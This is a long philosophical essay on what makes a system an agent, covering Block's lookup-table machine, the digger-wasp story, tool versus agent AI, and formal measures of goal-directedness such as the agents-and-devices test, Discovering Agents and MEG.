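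The list would be far too long to store. Even a much shorter exchange of 300 characters, using only the 26 letters and a space, has 27<sup>300</sup> possible strings, or about 10<sup>429</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so storing one string on each atom would take about 10<sup>349</sup> universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even without gibberish the list would be too long for a machine that has to talk for an hour. Block supposed, for the sake of argument, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words. At a hundred sentences an hour, that makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

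The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could keep talking if its memory filled the universe, with one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length, about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres. That memory would hold about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits, or 2<sup>610</sup>. He estimated that speech conveys about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second and reaches 2<sup>610</sup> in about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add less than a second. The machine also has to fetch its answers, and because no signal travels faster than light, the more distant parts of the memory are useless. Allowing for this reduces Shieber's estimate to about 27 seconds.

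Block had already replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. This seems right, but it also means the example tells us little about machines we might actually meet. After a few minutes of unrestricted conversation, we can be confident we aren't talking to a lookup table. Shieber argues elsewhere that a Turing test can in this way reveal the extra conditions on intelligence that its critics say it leaves out.

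Block explains what is wrong with the machine by comparing it to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems like a genius until you learn that he is just passing each grandmaster's moves to the other. This changes our opinion of him because he didn't think of the moves himself. But copying can't be the machine's only problem. Block points out in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape, with no programmers to copy. He thinks its processing lacks a certain richness, perhaps the use of general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more about it.

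Block doesn't think that knowing how something works counts against its intelligence. He imagines that we befriend some Martians, and that their psychologists and ours discover together that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. We would then know a good deal about how Martian minds work, but he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. He also says that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence will be its own, even though they designed it. Reading the string-searching machine's tape reveals that it only matches and copies, but that would be true even if no one had read the tape.

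Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine seems to lack agency too. Suppose that in her lines Aunt Bertha tries to coax the interrogator into visiting her. A person doing this would keep the visit in mind and change tactics when a hint failed. The machine's only record of its situation is its place in the list. Nothing in the machine represents the visit or compares the conversation so far with the intended outcome. The programmers did all of that beforehand, much as the person with MENACE's manual supplied the instruction to reward wins.

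Some critics reject Block's verdict. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, suspects that we focus on the trivial program that searches the table when we should consider the table as a whole. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some of its results in advance and storing them. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind, and software automatically made changes like this until only a table remained. Nobody would have had to write the table's replies. McDermott thinks the table would be as intelligent as the original model, though with a shorter lifespan, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the model.

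The table would give the same answers as the model, but Block argues that this isn't enough for intelligence. McDermott's argument, though, makes it hard to say at which step the intelligence would disappear. It may fade gradually as more of the computation is done in advance, in which case there is no sharp line between a thinking program and a table. Hanoch Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, so we might not need to look inside. None of these philosophers thinks that explaining how the machine works makes it unintelligent.

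### A body worked from Mars

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a different case in 1983, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. According to the passage Alex Byrne quotes in *Interpretivism*, the computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given any past history and any present stimulation, so it can make the body behave exactly as a person would. Peacocke says the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

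Byrne finds this verdict debatable, and he doesn't think the computer's location on Mars matters much. He says our considered opinion about the body's mental life should stay the same if someone shrank the computer and put it inside the skull. He thinks the Martians' evil intentions are inessential too. Without these details, the example is Block's machine in a human body, run by a list that pairs every possible history with a response. If the body in Peacocke's example isn't an agent, the reason may be the list rather than the outside control.

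To isolate the effect of outside control, we can replace the list with a Martian who, from Mars, watches the road through the body's eyes and works its legs with a joystick because he wants to post a letter. The Martian is the agent, with a goal and a view of the situation, and the body is his instrument. Suppose instead that surgeons have moved a woman's own brain to Mars and linked it to her body by radio, so that the signals travel just as far. If she wants to post a letter and her body crosses the road, most of us would probably still say that she crossed it.

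The body that the Martian moves with a joystick has no control of its own, because the goals and beliefs that explain its movements are the Martian's. We could discover this without knowing how the Martian's mind works. Learning everything about the woman's brain, meanwhile, would not make her a puppet.

Block's paper shows why it is usually wrong to call the programmer a program's real agent, as people sometimes do. He compares his machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because somebody at the other end hears the questions and answers them. But the programmers of his machine never hear the questions, and their influence ended when they finished the tape. Similarly, when a robot vacuum cleaner finds a chair in its way, the engineers who built it know nothing about the chair, so whatever takes account of the chair must be in the vacuum cleaner.

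### The wasp at the burrow

The insect story is about *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps. When a female is ready to lay her eggs, she paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, and goes in alone, as if to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

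The wasp in the story lacks flexibility. If she were trying to get the cricket into the burrow, we would expect her to try something else, such as pulling it straight in, when her usual method kept failing. But the experimenter discovers this by moving the cricket, without learning anything about her nerves, and she would have been just as rigid if he had never run the experiment. If another wasp did change her method, a biologist who could explain every nerve involved would not have this reason to call her a mere mechanism.

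The story is also badly one-sided, as the philosopher Fred Keijzer showed by tracing its origin in *The Sphex story* (2013). In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times and giving up before she did. But when he tried wasps of the same species in another colony, the first dragged her cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were the normal ones. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that also dropped the routine after a few trials. A popular biology book of 1931, apparently Wooldridge's source, described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left the Peckhams' result out.

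Jane Brockmann published a much more careful test in 1985. She moved each of 31 wasps' prey to fifteen different places in random order. Twelve wasps went back in to check all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and drew the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition, though far from universal, was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so for them the visit is part of bringing in the prey.

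Other experiments showed that digger wasps can be quite flexible. Around 1940 Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied a species in which each wasp looks after several nests at once. They replaced the burrows with plaster ones so they could count and change the caterpillars inside. A wasp would visit a nest without bringing food, and what she found there affected how much she brought later that day and even the next. She seems to have acted on a memory of what each nest needed. That is a fairly good reason to call her an agent, even if she sometimes gets stuck at the door, since a person who goes back three times to check that the stove is off is still an agent.

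Keijzer suspects that people like the story partly because it puts the wasp under the experimenter's complete control. He mentions a study in which moving objects stopped seeming alive once viewers could start the display themselves. If he is right, that may explain why cognitive scientists kept repeating the story, but it isn't evidence that wasps behave rigidly.

### What doing many things well shows

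A puppet can be as versatile as its puppeteer, so versatility can't show that a system controls itself. It is much better evidence that a system isn't a lookup table. Descartes relied on a similar idea in the seventeenth century. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, he allowed that a machine might produce certain words in response to certain stimuli. But he thought no machine could arrange its words to suit endlessly varied circumstances, as people can, and he took this ability as evidence of reason. He was right that nobody could build in a separate response for every circumstance, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to work that way.

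Kang-Sin Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses arithmetic to examine John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. To pass for a competent speaker, the room has to answer questions such as "What is 7,823 plus 4,567?" for any numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list all the answers, so it must contain a method for adding.

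Choi turns this into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can give, and C is the length of its complete description, including any stored data. A table of the hundred products of single digits, at about seven bits each, has a C of about 700, so I is about 0.01 using base-2 logarithms. As a table grows, C increases much faster than log N, and I shrinks towards zero. For a fixed program that multiplies numbers of any length, C stays the same while N grows without limit, so I also grows without limit. Choi says such a program knows multiplication, whereas the table has only memorized it.

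Nobody can test a system on infinitely many questions, but a moderate number may be enough if they are new and varied. An approximate table, which stores many examples and answers a new question by finding the most similar one, is harder to rule out. It would do well on anything close to its examples, so the best evidence comes from tasks unlike them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviews behavioural tests of language models and studies of their internals, and concludes that, with some qualifications, the models are more than approximate lookup tables. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls the lookup-table view "highly implausible" in the cases it discusses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that today's models can write extended, original and appropriate text across a wide range of subjects.

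Block doubted that avoiding a giant table would be enough for intelligence. He imagined a computer that controls a robot by calculating how all your neurons would change and making the robot do what you would do. He suspected that the computer would work out what you would think without thinking anything itself, though he said his argument was incomplete. In a note, he said that some symbol-manipulating devices are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. But a simulation that reproduced the effect of every neuron on every other would seem to mirror those relations rather well.

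Even if a broad and compact system must be doing some general processing, it may have no goals. Choi's multiplication program can multiply numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Adding a thousand other mathematical functions would make it broader but no more of an agent. To find out whether a system has a goal, we need to know whether it adapts to changed circumstances in ways that still lead to the same result. Finishing a long job despite unexpected obstacles is therefore better evidence of a goal than answering a thousand quiz questions.

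People can easily confuse a system's breadth with agency. For example, in 2022 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks, and called it "a generalist agent". Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Depending on the context, it produced words, button presses or joint movements. On about 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score.

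Gato's 604 tasks help justify calling it a "generalist", but they have little bearing on whether it is an agent. Under Russell and Norvig's broad definition, it would be an agent even if it could do only one task. Under a stricter definition, its status is less clear, because DeepMind trained it to imitate recordings of good performances, many of them by specialist programs that had learned to get high scores. Gato may have acquired something like those programs' goals, or it may only have learned to copy their behavior. One way to find out would be to knock a block out of the robot arm's grip, in a position that none of the recordings covered, and see whether the arm reached for it.

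DeepMind tested whether Gato could learn new tasks from a few extra examples. Earlier training helped, but mainly when the new task resembled the old ones. Training on other control tasks sped up learning of a new control task, while training only on text and images did not. So Gato had learned something general, within limits. I think it had a modest claim to agency when stacking blocks, since its movements depended on where the blocks were, and a much weaker one when captioning a photograph.

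### Tools, route planners and thermostats

It seems more natural to say that a thermostat is trying to do something than to say the same of a route planner such as Google Maps, even though the route planner does far more calculation. It compares many possible routes and can find a way round a closed road. But the thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on a boiler, which changes the temperature it measures next. The route planner displays a line on a map, and if the driver turns off her phone, it does nothing more to get her to the station.

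We can take away the thermostat's apparent agency without changing its calculation. Imagine a web page where a householder types in the temperature and reads "turn the heating on" or "leave it off". The page applies the same rule as the thermostat, but hardly anyone would say it was trying to keep the house warm. Conversely, if engineers put the route planner in a self-driving car, it becomes part of a system that takes people to the station. Whether a system pursues a goal therefore depends on how its parts connect with the world as well as on what they compute.

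Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar distinction between tools and agents in the early 2010s. In his account, both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then summarizes the result for a user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say a tool wants anything. If he is right, a tool could have nearly all the knowledge and skill of a very capable agent, and its competence would be almost no evidence of whether it was an agent. But a programmer might turn it into an agent by changing a single instruction.

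Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. One reason is economic. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and checking a machine's advice takes time. If a human accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns better if it can choose which data to collect, which parts of its input to examine, and how long to spend on a problem, and Gwern counts all of these choices as actions. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when to hold back.

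The economic argument gives people a reason to build agents, but it doesn't show that tools are already agents. The argument about intelligence uses the word "action" very broadly. A network that weights some words in a sentence more than others is choosing only in a very weak sense. A system that runs an experiment, looks at the result and decides which experiment to run next is a better candidate for agency, even if it pursues only information. Gwern also points out that many drivers follow a route planner's advice, which changes the traffic it is advising them about. This makes the planner less detached from the world than it looks, but unless it scores routes by their effect on traffic, the congestion it causes is a side effect, not a goal.

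In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a highly capable AI designed to have no agency. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own. If it worked, it might answer difficult questions in every science while having less agency than a wasp.

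The proposal is coherent, as far as anyone has shown, but a design isn't evidence that breadth and agency are actually separate in the most capable systems. If Gwern is right, a system like this would learn more slowly than one that could choose its own experiments. It would also be easy to misuse. Someone could ask it which action was most likely to bring about a certain result, carry out the action, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could do the same. Together, the program and the system would pursue a goal using a very good picture of their situation, even though the system that supplied the picture had no goal. An engineer who understood that system perfectly would still have to find out what it was connected to before knowing whether the combination pursued a goal.

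## Degrees of agency and attempts to measure them

A digger wasp, a thermostat and a program that only answers questions differ in several ways at once, and sorting them into agents and non-agents hides most of those differences. Many researchers therefore think agency comes in degrees. If they are right, someone who has read a machine's code has to say which features of agency it has and how much of each, not just whether it is an agent. Having read the code should help her do this.

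### Features that come apart

A system is closer to a clear case of an agent when it can change its methods when they fail, pursue many different goals, plan ahead, keep itself going, and act without constant instructions. It can have a lot of one feature and little of another. For example, a bacterium keeps itself alive without help but can't plan, while a chess computer plans many moves ahead but does nothing to keep itself switched on. A route planner can find the way to any address in the country, but it needs a user to request each route.

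MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight such dimensions in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Their example is a Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He has some freedom, because he can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off, and some influence, because the grass gets greener if he turns it on. He also adapts, because he would water less if someone replaced his grass with a kind that needs less water. The post divides adaptation into four dimensions: how quickly a system adapts, how well, to how many changes in its surroundings, and to how many changes of goal. The last two of the eight are self-preservation and coherence, which means pursuing the same goal from one decision to the next. Governments can be coherent enough to build a railway over decades, whereas early language-model agents such as AutoGPT soon strayed from their goals.

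On this account, a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish is more of one than a thermostat. AlphaGo is harder to place because it is more coherent than any human but has far fewer options. A single ranking would require deciding how much each dimension counts, and the list doesn't include weights. A human would rank above a thermostat on almost any weighting, but there may be no answer to whether a bacterium is more of an agent than a chess computer, just as there may be none to whether a swimmer is fitter than a weightlifter.

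The distinction between agents and other things can be real even if nobody can say where agency begins, though people sometimes argue otherwise. There is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but the Matterhorn is still a mountain. Similarly, a crow is an agent and a speck of dust isn't, even if nobody can decide about a robot vacuum cleaner. Scoring above zero on one or two dimensions isn't enough to make a thermostat a small agent, just as having some height isn't enough to make a molehill a small mountain.

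### The case for a threshold

According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), philosophers including Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas held that thermostats may behave in some ways as if they were agents but are not agents, while Russell and Norvig's textbook takes the opposite view. The paper recommends studying "as-if" agency whoever is right, because even a sceptic should want to know in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

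A 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposes a well-known set of conditions for agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents them as four conditions, all of which an agent must meet, though the original combines the last two. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. An agent must also have goals or norms that govern how it interacts with its surroundings, and it must adjust its actions in light of them.

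Van Lier, who objected to counting earthquakes as agents, also wants a narrower definition. She adopts the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent settles things. An animal has to eat before long, but it settles when to eat, which route to take to its food, and how fast to eat. Van Lier borrows Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability" to describe how far we can predict what an agent will settle on. If we know a man's character, we can predict roughly what he will do, but not exactly, because his own experiences have shaped him too.

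Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set an explicit threshold for agency. An agent's actions must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its environment, and must change all three in turn. It must also form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything else it finds. Single-celled organisms fail the test because their response to light seems to depend on what kind of organism they are, not on their individual histories. The Mars rover fails because people prescribe whether and how it explores. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time failed too, although they thought one could argue that some characters controlled by a language model in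 a simulated town were agents, at least inside the simulation.

One argument for a threshold is that we treat agents and machines differently. We trust agents but only rely on machines, so we should keep fail-safes in place for a system that has only some agent-like qualities. This is a good practical reason to draw a line, but it doesn't show that a sharp boundary exists. The law needs a voting age even though people mature gradually. The conditions for agency also come in degrees, since a system's memory might cover a day or ten years, and it might form one new goal or thousands.

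Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil add that we can never fully predict an agent's behaviour, because we can't know everything it has experienced. But whether something is an agent shouldn't depend on what we know about it, so it seems better to require only that its behaviour depend on its own history. Engineers could then use a complete log of a robot's experiences to help show that the robot met this condition.

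### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to calculate from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent. List's test was whether describing a system as an agent explains its behaviour well. Orseau and colleagues compare that description with one of the system as a "device", which states how it responds to each input. To describe the system as an agent, they state a goal and assume that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it.

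For each kind of description, they work out how probable the observed behaviour would be. This is an average over all the devices, or all the agents, that the observer considers possible, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour on the agent descriptions and D is its probability on the device descriptions.

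They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible moves, that makes 24 situations and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible tables of responses. As an agent, it was trying to reach one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it changed its target partway, the agent description was more likely only if it allowed for changes of goal. Neither description explained random movement well, but a triangle that moved randomly was judged 92 per cent likely to be a device.

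In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were about 98,000 to 1, far higher than for the direct trip to the magenta balloon, because the longer walk supplied more evidence. The odds therefore measure how confident an observer should be that the agent description is the better one, not how much of an agent something is. Similarly, a doctor can be more confident in diagnosing a mild infection than a severe one.

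One of their cases resembles the AI effect. The triangle followed the walls and looked as if it wanted to avoid them. But when described by a simple rule, to turn right on meeting a wall, it "seems to lose its agency aspect". The calculation gave the same result, but it included only the four balloons as possible goals, so it did not test the rule against the goal of avoiding walls.

Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, can play Go well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Yet a full mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. On this approach, an engineer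 who knew all those numbers could still have good reason to describe the network as an agent.

### A mover on a line

The result depends heavily on which mechanical descriptions the observer considers. In an invented example, something steps left or right along a row of cells numbered 1 to 16. An observer puts it in ten of the cells, 2 to 6 and 8 to 12, and watches one step from each. It always steps towards cell 7. Since it goes right from cell 6 and left from cell 8, no other cell could be its goal.

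Suppose the observer expects a device to contain a random table, with "left" or "right" equally likely for each cell. Such a table would produce these ten steps with probability (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1024. An agent would have one of the 16 cells as its goal, each equally likely, and would always step towards it, so the probability of the same ten steps is 1/16. If agent and device were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of an agent.

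A second observer knows that engineers like simple rules. She gives half of her prior probability for devices to the random tables and spreads the other half evenly over 16 rules of the form "move towards cell c". For her, the probability of the ten steps on the device descriptions is

1/2 × 1/1024 + 1/2 × 1/16 ≈ 0.032

The agent descriptions still give 1/16, or about 0.063, so the odds are only about 2 to 1. Watching for longer won't help her much, and can never raise the odds above 2 to 1, because each further step towards cell 7 fits her rule as well as it fits the goal.

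Something similar happens when people come to understand a machine. The odds fell from 64 to 2 although the mover was the same, because the second observer had a better mechanical description. But her rule still contains the goal, cell 7, as the practical rule for a chess computer did, so she hasn't found out that the mover lacks a goal. If she opened the mover and found 16 arrows that someone had set by tossing coins, she would know that the pattern was an accident.

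Orseau and colleagues noticed a general form of this problem. If a device can be any computer program, with shorter programs counting as more likely, then some devices contain a planner and a goal. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length of code for the planner. They suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which makes such a device description less likely to be chosen. But an observer who did that would be choosing between descriptions partly by how much computing they need, which depends on the descriptions as well as on the mover.

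### Whether it would adapt

Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach could count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently.

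In their main example a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose three times out of four and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese mostly on the right and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, the mouse should also start going left, away from the cheese, because that is now the best way to reach it.

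Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" to each variable in a diagram of causes. The mechanism is the rule by which that variable depends on the others. In their example of a mouse seeking cheese on ice, the mechanisms are how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually lies, and how the mouse chooses. A researcher changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's way of choosing changes in response. She can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so it must have cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

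They prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the agent must choose optimally in every situation and be able to learn about each change. A real mouse might want the cheese and still fail to notice that the ice had become more slippery.

Knowing how a system works helps here, because we can use that knowledge to predict what the system would do in situations nobody has tried. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. An engineer could make the thermostat adapt by adding a few lines of code that reverse its rule whenever switching the heater on makes the room colder. The new thermostat would pass the test, and she would know this because she understood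 completely how it worked.

Kenton and colleagues also say that an ordinary thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. They say much the same about most systems that engineers train by rewarding successful actions. The finished system won't adapt after training stops, but the training process would have produced a different system in a different environment. This helps explain where a system's goals came from, but in the thermostat's case it may show only that the designers are agents.

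### A number for goal-directedness

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Roughly, MEG measures how much better we can predict what a system does by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they need to know how something pursuing the goal would behave, and they don't want to assume that it would be good at it. So they consider every level of success that is possible and, for each level, take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This builds in as little as possible beyond the goal itself. MEG uses whichever of these models predicts the system best:

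MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>m</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log m(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here U is the goal, written as a function that scores outcomes, and π is the system's actual policy. One of the models is m, D is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is what directly influences that decision, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts each decision, and the second measures how well random guessing would.

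Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of its behaviour assigns a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log(1/2), or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

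The score can be read as the average evidence from each decision that the goal, rather than pure chance, explains the behaviour. After ten decisions, the odds in favour of the goal are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1024 to 1, for the perfect mouse and typically about 7 to 1 for the 80 per cent mouse. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so high scores from large and small problems are not directly comparable.

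MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the values in the scoring function by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the full 0.69, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as always running towards it. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

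MEG compares a goal only with chance, so discovering a simple mechanical rule for the mouse's behaviour would not lower its score, though it might lower the odds that Orseau and colleagues calculate. But MEG can't distinguish a mouse that would adapt from one that wouldn't. The coin-tossed arrows that happen to point towards cell 7 would get the highest score for the goal of reaching it. MEG measures how well a goal fits what a system does, and finding out whether the fit is an accident still requires something like the test in *Discovering Agents*.

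### A goal for every system

MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases where the goal is unknown by searching a class of goals for the one that fits best, but someone also has to choose that class. If the class included the goal of doing exactly what the system does, any system that always responded the same way to the same inputs would get the maximum score.

McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result about beliefs and goals together. They represent both by an imagined environment in which a success may or may not occur. An observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to a system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system qualifies for at least one attribution, if only a trivial one. A behaviour can be uniquely optimal for some attribution if and only if it is deterministic. A random behaviour is a mixture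 of deterministic ones, so if it were optimal, each of those would be optimal too. For any deterministic behaviour, there is an imagined environment in which success becomes impossible once the system does anything else.

In this framework, then, a deterministic system's behaviour is easier to specify completely by a goal. This can change if the system's memory is limited. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Her best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives her a one in four chance of taking the second.

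The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025). The paper questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt. The challenge is serious if we ask only whether some goal fits the behaviour. But Orseau and colleagues also give goals different prior weights, and an observer could give very little weight to a goal that takes as long to state as the behaviour it explains. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't yet use their framework to tell which attributions are better than others, and they doubt that it would often be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does.

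They also found that the attributed beliefs change over time in an odd way. An optimal system should behave as if it had not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. For example, a woman who can't remember whether she turned off the stove goes home to check. The stove is very likely off, but she acts as though it were on, because going home makes a difference only if it is on.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, restrict the possible attributions in another way, by assuming that we know exactly what happens inside the system. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which someone must act without seeing the whole situation.) They ask whether we can consistently read the system's physical states as beliefs. When new information arrives, the next state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would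 produce from the previous one. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those beliefs and some goal.

A simple robot could meet this standard if it had a counter that went up by one when it smelled food on the left and down by one when it smelled food on the right. We could interpret zero as the belief that left and right are equally likely. If smells are correct three times out of four, a count of one should mean that the food is on the left with probability 3/4, and a count of two should mean 9/10, as Bayes' rule requires. If the robot then goes left when the count is positive and right when it is negative, we can say that it is trying to find the food. If the counter reset to zero after every third smell, this interpretation would fail, and we would learn that by examining the counter.

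It would be just as consistent to suppose that smells are right two times out of three, in which case counts of one and two would mean 2/3 and 4/5. Biehl and Virgo accept that a consistent interpretation may not match the robot's real surroundings, since an agent can reason well from a false picture of the world. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it. Knowing everything about the counter therefore rules out many interpretations of what the robot believes, but more than one remains.

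### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that the problem is unavoidable. Each of the four conditions they take from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices a reference frame. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they repeat Niels Bohr's example of someone holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put into our causal model, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test. We also need some principle to exclude trivial goals, because otherwise a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

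Abel and colleagues' argument about adaptation resembles the puzzle about MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine for playing noughts and crosses. A system that responds differently to different inputs adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

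They make a good case that the answer is relative to a frame, but a weaker case that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at walking pace relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground, and both speeds are measurable facts. Similarly, once we have specified where the thermostat ends and what counts as adapting, whether it adapts is a fact. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. If Mr Jones's sprinkler is broken, he has no power over his lawn but can still walk around the garden, which a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass would leave out. Choosing a frame is also different from being ignorant. An engineer who learns how the thermostat works can keep using her earlier frame and will get the same answer.

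Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their objections to MEG, they imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so they say that any agent counts as pursuing it. But MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, which is surely right. They acknowledge the score in a footnote, and reply that the mouse is then as goal-directed towards the cheese as any mouse in that grid could be.

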